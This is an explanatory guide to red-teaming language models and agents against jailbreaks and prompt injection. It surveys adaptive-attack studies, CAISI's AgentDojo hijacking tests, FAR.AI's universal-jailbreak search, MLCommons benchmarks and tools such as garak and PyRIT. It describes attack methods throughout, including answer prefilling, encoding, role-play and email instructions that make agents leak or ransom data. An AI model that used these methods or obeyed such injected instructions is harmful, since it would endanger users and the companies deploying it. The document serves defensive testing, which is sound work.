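Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tried to break twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some of the defences add wording to the prompt, for example to mark which text to trust. Others train the model on known attacks or put a separate filter model in front of it. Two, including MELON, depend on a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about.

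For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. All of these attacks worked by repeatedly proposing an attempt, scoring the result and revising the best attempts. Some used a model trained to attack through reinforcement learning, which rewards success, while others had a model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges.

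Originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. For two defences that add wording to the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to above 95%, and for one that retrains the model, it rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant filter still let through 71% of attacks. On a subset of scenarios that both human contestants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

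The conditions favoured the attackers. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power, gave the learning attacker the methods section of each defence's paper, and gave the search attack each filter's confidence scores. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. A stranger who emails a company's assistant would see none of this, and the contestants' perfect score combines the efforts of hundreds of people. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often a real outsider would succeed, but they show that attacks can succeed more often than the original near-zero figures suggested. The complaint about inside knowledge also applies less to the contest, because nobody told the contestants whether a defence was in place.

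### The agent-hijacking tests

A smaller experiment allows a cleaner comparison because only the attacks changed, not the model. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, described it in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. Its staff used AgentDojo, a free framework from ETH Zurich in which an agent carries out office, travel, messaging and banking tasks and encounters data containing hidden instructions. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted previously known attacks much better than the version before it.

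The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. The team developed the attacks on one random set of office tasks and measured them on another, so the increase does not come from tuning the attacks to the test. The same attacks worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker can succeed without knowing much about the system around the model. These results come from one 2024 model in one simulated setting, so they provide little evidence of how current models would score.

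CAISI also measured how repeated attempts affect success, using five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to copying a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on the first try and 80% after 25 tries. Rates varied widely between tasks, so a company worried about its customer list should look at the rate for stealing data rather than the average.

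### What later tests found

Later work supports the same conclusion, although the size of the gap varies widely. *The Attacker Moves Second* had reported a 96% attack success rate against the retrained model, MetaSecAlign. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences including MetaSecAlign, MELON and one of the filters on a small open model, and found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The set-ups differ too much to explain the difference between the two figures. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing such defences, found that adaptive attacks did significantly better than static ones against nearly all of them.

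*AutoDojo* (2026) identifies one reason why static results make a defence look better than it is. Its static attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no added defence, so any added defence would have appeared to work. *AutoDojo* also found a few cases, mostly against weak defences, in which its adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Its method required every new attack to differ from the known ones, a restriction that a real attacker would have no reason to follow.

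Kurakin and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon against attacking models of different strengths in November 2026. It resisted the three weaker attackers in every scenario, but it resisted the strongest in 87% of scenarios when that attacker had 150 queries and in 66% when it had 320. Testers who had stopped at the weaker attackers would have reported a perfect score. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, so these figures do not describe the product that customers use. The attackers' goals were also harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse.

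### What the EU Code and the US guidance ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI developers to show they meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission, July 2025) covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement of the underlying rules was due to start on 2 August 2026. The chapter would not cover the company with the email assistant, but it might cover the supplier of its model.

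The chapter says developers testing what a model can do should match the ability of relevant misuse actors to get the most out of it, for instance through better prompts, added tools or further training. Tests of safeguards should use at least state-of-the-art techniques, including attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning. Testers should have enough computing power, staff and time, and the chapter says at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

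*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to say which actors their security measures should stop from stealing a model. Its glossary defines one such group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, have major attack infrastructure and start with no access to the organisation. This profile doesn't suit a jailbreak test, because it describes a break-in, as RAND's levels do.

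The U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary guidance (second public draft, January 2025) gives more direct advice about red teams. It recommends comparing the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor. If the team falls short, the developer can compensate by giving it more access or dividing a difficult task into pieces. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker could, and any harmless substitute it attempts should be no harder to achieve than the real harm. For the email assistant, a company that can pay for three weeks of testing instead of six could give its testers the system prompt and a description of the filters.

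Both documents tie the attacker to a specific scenario, and the EU chapter adds that the effort should be proportionate to the risk. Neither standard requires testing against an attacker with unlimited means.

### Three objections

If testers may assume unlimited time and computing power, every system might fail, and the company would learn nothing from the test. This is a fair criticism of some research. Nasr and colleagues studied whether each defence could be broken and deliberately left out how hard it was to break. But a company choosing between two products mostly needs to know how hard each one is to break.

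Strong attackers can still reveal differences between systems when the test has a budget. All 13 models in the Gray Swan contest failed, but at very different rates. When Kurakin and colleagues gave their strongest attacker its full budget, Gemini 4 Argon resisted attack in 66% of scenarios, compared with 1% for three leading open-weight models. FAR.AI's cost estimates also differed widely between models.

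Some defences also survive an adaptive attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that survived used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This result is encouraging for short secrets that the code can recognise, but a customer list that an assistant has reworded or translated would be much harder to catch. It is less clear how well other defences outside the model would work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using attackers who know the rules being enforced to test defences that check an agent's actions, and describes the outcome as unknown.

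Cost is a more practical problem, since the hired team's $90,000 could exceed a small company's whole security budget. The company can spend the money in stages, starting with published attacks. If these succeed, it has something to fix before it pays any specialists. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests a similar order for testing what a model can do, with cheap tests first and costly ones if the results are unclear or worrying. This approach saves money only if the cheap attacks succeed, because if they fail, the company still knows little about whether specialists would succeed.

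Strong testing can also cost less than hiring consultants for six weeks. The prizes in Nasr and colleagues' contest came to $500 per challenge, not counting the platform, the computing and the organisers' time. However much a company spends, it cannot imitate some attackers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that imitating a malicious actor realistically may be dangerous or unethical, and that an organisation may lack the attacker's niche expertise. In that case, the company should test as far as it can and report the remaining gap with the result.

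The last objection is that most real attackers are weak. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) want red teams to concentrate on real-world attacks, which they also describe as often simple, though they cite only one source for that description. Even if most attackers are weak, the company has to consider how much each kind of attacker could take as well as how often each turns up. One team that steals the customer list does more harm than a hundred attackers who fail.

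The objection is right that a company whose assistant obeys an attack email copied from a blog should fix that before it worries about specialists. Filters that specialists can bypass are still worth having because, as Nasr and colleagues agree, they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### What "plausible" rules out

Many attackers can be left out of the plan because they lack a reason or an opportunity to attack. A foreign intelligence agency is far more capable than the competitor's hired team, but it has little reason to want the customer list of a company that sells office furniture. If the company also supplies a defence ministry, the plan should include the agency.

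A planner can often estimate the attacker's motive in money. A competitor who expects to gain $50,000 from the list would lose money by spending $90,000 to steal it, so the plan could assume a smaller team or a shorter attack. If the list is worth $1 million, six weeks may be too short. Such estimates are rough, and some attackers act out of spite or curiosity, but the estimates help the company choose a budget. The plan should also account for opportunity. If the assistant reads mail only from approved addresses, an outsider first has to take over a business partner's account. That is still possible, so the plan should include the extra step.

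An attacker can be plausible without being likely. In any given year, there may be only a small chance that a competitor hires such a team, but the plan should still include the team if the loss would be serious. A company can also call any attacker implausible to avoid an expensive test. The plan should therefore name the attackers it excludes and give the reason for each, so that someone outside the project can disagree.

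These judgements need revising when the facts change. For example, a new attacking model may put specialist methods within reach of people who could not have used them a year earlier. Under the EU chapter, developers should add a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for incomplete tests, circumvented safeguards and later improvements in the model. A company could similarly give its testers eight weeks when it expects an attack to last six.

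### When a weaker attacker is the right choice

Sometimes the strongest plausible attacker is weak. An attacker can get little beyond an embarrassing screenshot from a chatbot that reads out a shop's opening hours and has no access to private data or tools. Testing it with published attacks is probably enough, but the company should reconsider if it later connects the chatbot to customer accounts.

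Routine checks are another case, since a company may change its assistant's system prompt every week and cannot hire specialists each time. Rerunning the 100 known jailbreaks after each change will show whether an old weakness has returned. The EU chapter similarly allows lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, at set points between the full assessments.

A third case is when the harm depends on how much the model helps. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to measure the risk a model adds beyond the tools people already have. An expert who could carry out the attack alone gains little from the model, so the test should assume someone with less knowledge of the field. That person might still have a very good jailbreak, perhaps one copied from an expert, so the plan should assume little domain knowledge and a high attacker level.

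Researchers may also choose a weaker attacker to compare defences under fixed conditions, which is reasonable if they limit their claims to those conditions. *RAISED* (2026), a method for training agents to resist prompt injection, claims robustness only against static attacks. Its developers also tried an adaptive attack tool on their model, but the tool never received a signal it could use to improve its attempts. They did not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

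## Testing with published attacks

The employee who pasted 100 known jailbreaks into the company's assistant ran the simplest possible test at this level. It probably made the assistant look safer than it was, because the model's developer could also find those jailbreaks online and may have already defended against them. In a better test, testers write new text based on the ideas behind published attacks. This requires no secret methods, but it takes more than an afternoon.

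### Why copied prompts stop working

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expect a copied prompt to do worse than a new one that uses the same mechanism, because developers patch exact prompts once those prompts circulate widely. In one method they collected, the attacker presents an invented technical manual with gaps and asks the model to complete it. Training a model to refuse one such manual may leave it vulnerable to another.

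Filters have the same weakness. *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails*, from the security company F5, describes a study of filter models in which Qwen3Guard-8B, one of the strongest, detected about 91% of attacks in public benchmarks but only 33.8% of attacks that were new to it. The accuracy of an IBM filter fell only modestly, but it started at 56%. In its own tests, F5 found that general-purpose models also resisted public attack sets much better than new variations of the same attacks.

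How quickly a public attack loses effectiveness depends on the developer. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* reports testing one prompt on several generations of models. Without extended reasoning, the prompt succeeded on 99.4% of harmful requests to Kimi K2.5 and on 20% of those to its successor, Kimi K3. With extended reasoning, the rates were 23.5% and 0%. These figures come from one run of 179 requests. By contrast, a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026).

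Copied prompts still belong in the test. They take almost no effort to run, and any success is urgent because anyone can paste the same text. The employee's 98 failed jailbreaks are harder to interpret, since the developer may have blocked the wording but not the technique behind it.

### From a forum post to a test

A fuller test at this level has six steps:

1. Collect attack methods from papers, code repositories, and the forums and chat servers where people share jailbreaks.
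2. Work out the mechanism of each method, meaning how it might get past the safeguards.
3. Write a new attack that uses the mechanism and has a slot for any harmful request.
4. Combine the methods with one another.
5. Screen each combination on a few requests and drop those that rarely work.
6. Run the survivors on the full set of requests.

FAR.AI followed these steps on a large scale for its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published in July 2026 together with the AI Security Leaderboard. The standard lists attack methods that every leading model should withstand. FAR.AI reasons that defences against these attacks have already been described publicly and that several leading developers already use them.

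Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and rebuilt most of them instead of copying the text. They devised a few themselves, which would strictly count as proprietary.

| Kind of technique | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request and can work as an attack alone |
| Augmentation | 21 | Strengthens the attack, for example with a persona or a false claim of authority |
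| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the model's first answer |

Each attack combines one core strategy with any selection of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. The researchers allowed only one transformation because models often cannot read text that has gone through several. Including or omitting each of 21 augmentations gives 2²¹ selections, or about two million, and pairing those with 23 core strategies gives 48 million combinations before counting transformations. Some combinations make no sense, but more than 100 million valid ones remain.

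Nobody can test that many, so the researchers drew two samples. For the first, they generated 1,000 attacks, spreading the core strategies evenly and choosing everything else at random. For the second, one experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations of the same techniques, and also had to use every core strategy about equally often so that no favourite would dominate the sample.

### Choosing the requests and screening the attacks

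To test the attacks, Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests, or attacker goals, with 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the goals openly state a harmful purpose. The other half, which outside experts reviewed, state no purpose but ask for specific technical information that has little legitimate use. An attack has to work on both kinds, so it cannot succeed just by hiding the attacker's intent.

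The researchers also gave each model every goal ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 complied with none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15. Any company should copy this check, because it takes little effort and a goal that the target answers anyway can't show whether the attack works.

Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 goals against four models would take 2.16 million attempts. The researchers used a three-stage funnel instead, and tracked each attack separately for each model and domain.

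| Stage | Goals per domain | Success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | At least 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | At least 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | At least 54 (75%) |

An attack that passes the last stage is a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain. Stage 1 takes 240,000 attempts, a ninth of the full number, and rejects few good attacks. If all requests are equally hard, an attack that works on 75% of them has only about a 3% chance of failing Stage 1. An attack that works on 25% has an 11% chance of passing, but the later stages will almost certainly remove it.

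A small company can use the same design. For the email assistant, an engineer could rebuild published prompt injections, make 200 combinations and use the 20 goals that the specialists chose. Screening each combination on four goals takes 800 emails. If ten combinations achieve at least two of the four, testing those ten on all 20 goals takes another 200. The total is 1,000 emails, compared with 4,000 for testing every combination on every goal.

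The company should change one rule, however, and have the engineer investigate every success in the screen, including those from combinations that do not advance. FAR.AI discards an attack that works on one goal in eight because it is looking for methods an attacker can reuse across a whole domain, but a thief needs to steal the customer list only once.

### What the test found

FAR.AI ran the test in June and July 2026 and counted a jailbreak if it was universal in at least one domain. Because the samples differ in size, the rates are more informative than the counts.

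| Model | Random sample: universal jailbreaks | Rate | Expert's sample: universal jailbreaks | Rate | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 6.3% | 385 of 500 | 77% | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 1.8% | 231 of 500 | 46% | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0 of 500 | 0% | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0 of 500 | 0% | Over $14,000, if one exists |

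The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. They also depend on the method of calculation. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as the cheapest domain for Grok 4.5, at $24. An alternative estimate by Timm and colleagues, which discounts near-duplicate jailbreaks, makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 failed, at $206. The models rank in the same order under both methods.

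FAR.AI's launch post also describes $58 as enough for an attack that extracts harmful information in every domain. The technical results support a narrower claim, because neither sample contained a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and the random sample contained none for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Filters in front of the models may explain part of this. When the researchers sent the biological requests without a jailbreak, the providers' systems blocked 81% to 100% of them before either model could answer. Gemini's provider blocked less than 3% of requests in any other domain, and Grok's blocked 39% of chemical requests and very few others. Anthropic's system blocked every request in every domain for Claude Fable 5. But filters that react to the plain request cannot explain everything, because GPT-5.6 Sol's provider blocked few chemical or explosives requests and the model still withstood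 every attack in those domains.

Newer versions are not always safer. The red-teamer's sample contained ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four domains. A company should therefore repeat the test when its supplier updates the model.

### How much skill adds

The two samples measure skill unusually cleanly because the red-teamer and the random search had the same techniques. The red-teamer's combinations became universal jailbreaks 12 times as often as the random ones against Grok 4.5 (77% versus 6.3%) and 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The raw counts understate this difference because the red-teamer had half as many attempts.

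Most of the expert red-teamer's advantage came from knowing which techniques to leave out. The expert relied on a small set that raised the success rate, while the random sample included many that did nothing or made the attack worse. The expert's jailbreaks also tended to work in more domains. However, both samples exposed the same weak points. Across the two weaker models and five domains, the success rates of the random and expert attacks rose and fell together closely (a rank correlation of 0.93).

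A lack of skill therefore does little more than delay an attacker facing a weak target. Someone who combines these techniques at random will need about 16 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert needs one or two for Grok and two or three for Gemini. An attacker with software to run the attempts can try 56 combinations without much difficulty, so a planner cannot dismiss the curious stranger just for not knowing which techniques work.

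Against the two stronger models, the expert's choices made no visible difference. These techniques may be unable to beat those models in any combination, or the red-teamer may have needed to see the models' responses and adjust. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations because the researchers fixed every attack in advance. It also measures only one expert's judgement. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any model, so the expert rates for the weaker models could have been higher.

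Testers have reason to use both kinds of sample. Random combinations give an unbiased estimate of how common working attacks are, and they need no specialist. A knowledgeable person finds more working attacks for the same money, and a day of their time may be more useful than thousands of extra random attempts.

### Newer models

Other testers have covered some of the newer models that Google and OpenAI have released since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a jailbreak attempt will obtain help with chemical or biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, the chance was 5.7% for chemical and 6.2% for biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical weapons.

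These percentages are not comparable with FAR.AI's, because Gray Swan's figures are for single attempts, while FAR.AI's rates show what share of attacks work on most requests in a domain. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public red-teaming contests but keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data. This keeps the test useful for longer, but outsiders cannot check the items.

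Published methods still work very well against some recent open-weight models. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked the model directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and it complied with 0.3% of requests. A tester who had only asked directly would have reported that the model was almost perfectly safe. When the researchers supplied the opening of the model's answer, using the same short text every time, it complied with up to 99.4% of requests.

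### MLCommons and the resilience gap

FAR.AI counts the attacks that work. MLCommons, in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, instead measured how much less safe a model becomes under attack. Goel and colleagues started with 1,200 requests in 12 categories of harm, from hate to violent crime, and recorded how often each model gave a safe answer. They then rewrote every request with each of a set of publicly known tactics and measured again. The difference is the resilience gap:

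resilience gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack

Under attack, the average safe rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1% for 39 text models and from 83.3% to 58.0% for five models that also accept images. The fall was similar in most categories of harm, so the tactics seem to weaken safeguards generally. The exception was sexual content, where the safe rate fell by only six points but was already just 59% without an attack.

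The gap can mislead a buyer who looks only at that number. A model that answers safely 95% of the time normally and 75% under attack has a gap of 20 points. A model that does so 60% and 55% of the time has a gap of only five points, although it is less safe in both conditions. The grades can also mislead. On the scale in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a model can earn "Good" while giving unsafe answers up to 23% of the time, because MLCommons grades each model relative to a reference model.

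Averaging over tactics can also understate what an attacker could do. Suppose nine tactics never work on a model and a tenth always does. The average safe rate under attack is 90%, yet an attacker who tries all ten will succeed with every request. Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. A few tactics caused much of the drop in safe rates and the weakest had almost no effect overall, but nearly every tactic lowered at least one model's safe rate by more than 30 points. They therefore recommend testing a broad range of tactics and warn that the score depends heavily on which ones the testers choose.

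Version 0.5 covered only open-weight models and withheld their names, so it was mainly a trial of the method. Version 0.7 contains no scores, and MLCommons describes it as "not a Benchmark release". In February 2026, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues explained in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that they did not yet know how reliably the AI judge scored each type of attack, so publishing comparisons could mislead people.

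They also identified a problem with how version 0.5 chose its attacks. The testers had grouped prompts under loose descriptive labels, and such collections tend to contain too many famous jailbreaks, such as role-play, and too few obscure ones. If a later model scores better, nobody can be sure whether the model improved or the mix of attacks changed.

Version 0.7 therefore sorts attacks by mechanism and assigns every prompt to exactly one category. Testers choose attacks from across the categories, write several variants of each and report results by category. A company can label attacks by mechanism without adopting the whole system. If the engineer who tests the email assistant labels each of the 200 combinations by its main mechanism, the report might show that the assistant resists encoded text but often obeys messages that impersonate a manager. Developers can use these results to decide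 what to fix, which they couldn't do with a single overall percentage.

The two MLCommons versions and FAR.AI's test are of limited use to this company because they all study a user who types harmful requests into a model. Maple and colleagues explicitly exclude indirect prompt injection, and FAR.AI tested models through a plain chat interface without tools or tasks. A model with a perfect score on all three could still follow instructions hidden in an email.

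### How much a pass is worth

A model that withstands a random sample of 1,000 attacks has passed a meaningful test. If just 0.3% of all valid combinations were universal jailbreaks, a sample of that size would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. The rate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore very probably lower. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so there could still be a great many working jailbreaks that the sample missed. The automated judge also missed nearly a quarter of the successes that people recognised, so some jailbreaks in the sample may have gone uncounted.

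Testers can also get harmful answers without finding a universal jailbreak. An attack that works on half the requests in a domain falls short of FAR.AI's threshold, but a patient attacker could make good use of it. However, some answers that count as successes may be useless, because the researchers checked whether they were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct.

The largest omission is adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because running them across so many attacks and goals would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods are especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models that passed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has used an automated adaptive attack to find universal jailbreaks for earlier systems with strong safeguards.

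FAR.AI therefore calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A system's failure is much easier to interpret than a pass, because it shows that a person with no special knowledge could attack it successfully. If all the rebuilt attacks fail, the company has good evidence that the system can resist the curious stranger, but very little that it can resist the hired team.

A system can also pass by refusing too much. An email assistant that ignored every message from outside would resist all 200 combinations but be useless, so the engineer should mix ordinary emails into the test and count how many the assistant handles properly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that similarly combines a test of refusals under common attack techniques with measurements of how often models answer harmless requests.

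## Testing with open-source tools

An engineer who rebuilds published attacks by hand still has to send each one, read the answer and record the result. Open-source tools automate this work and come with large collections of attacks, so a company can run hundreds of tests in an afternoon and repeat them after every change. The tests reveal more if the tool attacks the system the way the assumed attacker would.

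### The parts of a tool

Most of these tools have the same five parts. A library supplies the attacks, and converters change their form, for example by rewording, translating or encoding the text. A connector sends each attack to the target and collects the answer, a judge scores that answer, and a report records the results. Three of the main projects, garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, use different names for these parts.

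| Part | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack library | Probes | Datasets and attacks | Plugins |
| Converters | Buffs | Converters | Strategies |
| Connector | Generators | Targets | Targets |
| Judge | Detectors and evaluators | Scorers | Graders |
| Report | Run report and hit log | Stored results and a summary | Report view |

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes a Promptfoo run that uses three AI models: the target, one that writes the attacks and one that grades the answers. Replacing either of the other two models can change the score even if the target stays the same, so the test report should name all three.

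### One run, from configuration to finding

Suppose the engineer tests the company's email assistant with Promptfoo. The set-up in Promptfoo's *Getting started* begins with a description of the application's purpose. The engineer writes that the assistant reads and sends email for staff, may look up customers for an employee, and must never send customer data outside the company. Promptfoo uses this description to write attacks and to grade the answers, so a careless description makes both worse.

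The engineer then connects the assistant and selects plugins, each of which produces attacks for one kind of weakness, such as leaking personal data. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists a default of five tests per plugin. That is very few for data theft, the harm the company fears most, so the engineer raises the number to 50 for it. Strategies then rework the tests, for example into jailbreaks that develop over several messages.

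When the run starts, a cloud service writes the first attacks and the engineer's computer sends them to the assistant. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, the software follows up a failed attack with a new one based on the earlier attempts. It stops when an attack succeeds or it reaches the limit on attempts. Because new attacks may draw on the assistant's earlier answers, the engineer should connect a test mailbox with invented customers.

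The report sorts failures by type and severity and shows the text of each exchange. Suppose it lists a case where the assistant emailed 40 customer names to an outside address. The engineer checks the outgoing mail to confirm this, then repeats the attack 20 times. It works six times. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software security non-profit, recommends recording the steps that reproduce a finding and how often they work.

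The headline success rate in a report also needs checking. In a sample run in Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios*, PyRIT asks GPT-4o to decode an offensive term written in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. However, the one baseline attempt, without the encoding, also succeeded, so the run gives no evidence that the encoding got past a safeguard. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes an experimental feature that is meant to address a similar problem by recording what a model will do without any attack.

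### Four tools and the attackers they imitate

| Tool | Recent version | What it does | Attacker it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 0.18.0 | Scans a model or application with a large set of ready-made probes | Someone who tries every known attack without studying the target |
| PyRIT | 1.2.1 | Lets testers script attacks that run over several turns | Anyone from a novice to a patient specialist, depending on the script |
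| Promptfoo | 0.125.1 | Writes attacks for a particular application and can test each software build | A user who knows what the application does and has an AI model write attacks |
| AgentDojo | 0.1.35 | Plants instructions in data that an agent reads during its tasks | An outsider who can send the agent an email or edit a file it will read |

These versions will go out of date quickly. On 9 November 2026, Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) still listed garak 0.17.1 and PyRIT 1.1.0.

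NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes for weaknesses such as jailbreaks, data leaks and invented facts. By default, garak runs every active probe and collects five answers to each prompt. That is usually enough to expose an attack that works half the time, but about 95% of scans will miss one that works 1% of the time. Most of garak's probes suit the second attacker level, although some now adapt the attack to the target's answers.

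Microsoft's *PyRIT* includes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a framework for programmers. An engineer can use the framework to script an attack that starts with a harmless question and adapts to each answer as it moves towards its goal. The simulated attacker is about as capable as the script and the model behind it. Help Net Security's *PyRIT* describes the toolkit as a way to automate an expert's more mundane tasks, and cautions against substituting it for manual red teaming.

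Promptfoo is free to download, but a default run belongs to the fourth attacker level, as does a PyRIT run in which a model composes the attacks. The company behind Promptfoo agreed to join OpenAI, and its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep the tool open source. Promptfoo's default judge is an OpenAI model, so a company whose assistant also runs on one may want a judge from another developer.

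Unlike the other three, AgentDojo (by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues) lets the tester choose the tasks, model, defence and attack separately. Invariant Labs, a security company, notes that the evaluation suite has no fixed prompt injections built in. The simulated attacker is therefore only as strong as the attack the tester chooses. This is how CAISI could measure success rates of 11% and 81% for the same model in the same framework.

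AgentDojo also has an unusually reliable judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary code checks the simulated environment after each task, for example to see whether an email was sent or money moved. The framework also measures whether the agent completed the user's task.

AgentDojo's main limitation is that the office is simulated. A good result applies to the model and defence in that office, but the company's own assistant may have different tools and permissions. The tasks are also fairly simple. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful. A defence that ignores every instruction in an email could do well in AgentDojo and fail at ordinary work in AgentDyn.

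Running several tools helps a company less than it might expect, because the tools share attacks. PyRIT's encoding test is modeled on a garak probe and uses the same default data. Both garak and Promptfoo include GOAT, an attack method from Meta. A system that passes all three tools may therefore have been tested against many of the same attacks more than once.

### The threat model built into a tool

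CSET argues that every red-teaming tool has a threat model built into its design. The tool's data, supported formats, interface and degree of automation determine which attackers it can imitate. If these features don't match the threat the company cares about, the results can be misleading. In CSET's example, a tool that uses prompt injection to make a company's assistant leak data by email would reveal little about whether the same assistant might destroy digital infrastructure while working for an ordinary user, with no attacker involved.

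A test of the email assistant could easily have such a mismatch. The simplest way to connect a scanner is through the chat window, but then no attack would arrive by email, which is the same gap the employee's 100 jailbreaks left. To imitate an outsider, the engineer has to write a connector that delivers each attack as incoming mail, asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, and checks what the assistant sends out.

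A team's skills can also cause a mismatch between the tool and the threat. CSET notes that a team with limited coding ability has to choose a tool with a ready-made interface, even if another would fit the threat better. The company may then test whatever the interface offers. CSET therefore recommends asking, before choosing a tool, whether it can reach the whole system, whether it gives testers the same access as the assumed attacker, and whether that attacker would adapt. The team should also check that the tool saves full logs and that someone still maintains it.

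This argument applies more strongly to ready-made scanners than to frameworks, which testers can adapt to their own threat model. Some details of CSET's survey are also out of date. It describes garak as having a fixed set of prompts, but NVIDIA now lists adaptive probes as well. CSET did not measure how often a poor match leads to a wrong conclusion, but the chat-window example shows how easily it could.

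### Default or custom attacks

Default attacks are a sensible start because they need almost no preparation. However, like any copied prompt, they become less effective over time. For example, garak's library still includes version 11.0 of DAN, a role-play jailbreak from ChatGPT's early days. A scan made up mostly of such probes will probably detect no vulnerabilities, whether or not the system is secure.

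Probes may be stale if almost every model passes them, or if nobody has added an attack to the library for many months. The engineer can check by running the same scan on an older model with known weaknesses. If that model passes too, the scan cannot distinguish a strong system from a weak one.

Scores that compare models can hide the opposite problem. garak's *Calibration* explains how the tool compares the target with a group of recent models:

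Z-score = (target's pass rate − group's average pass rate) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose the comparison models resist a probe 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the target resists it 55% of the time. The target's Z-score is +1.5, which garak labels much better than average, although the attack still works 45% of the time. garak's *FAQ* also warns that scores from different probes have no common scale and no scientific validity, so adding them up would not give a meaningful measure either.

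Custom attacks take more work but fit the system better. OWASP recommends starting with a set of current attacks and adapting them to the data an attacker would want and the actions the system can take. For the email assistant, a generic request for a forbidden recipe would become an attempt to make it forward the customer list. The engineer should also remove attacks whose success wouldn't matter to the company, since hundreds of easy passes on irrelevant tests can inflate the overall score.

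### The model alone or the whole system

Most tools can test either a bare model or a complete application. Testing the model alone is cheaper and shows what would happen if the filters failed, which helps when choosing a supplier, but it gives little information about how secure the complete application is.

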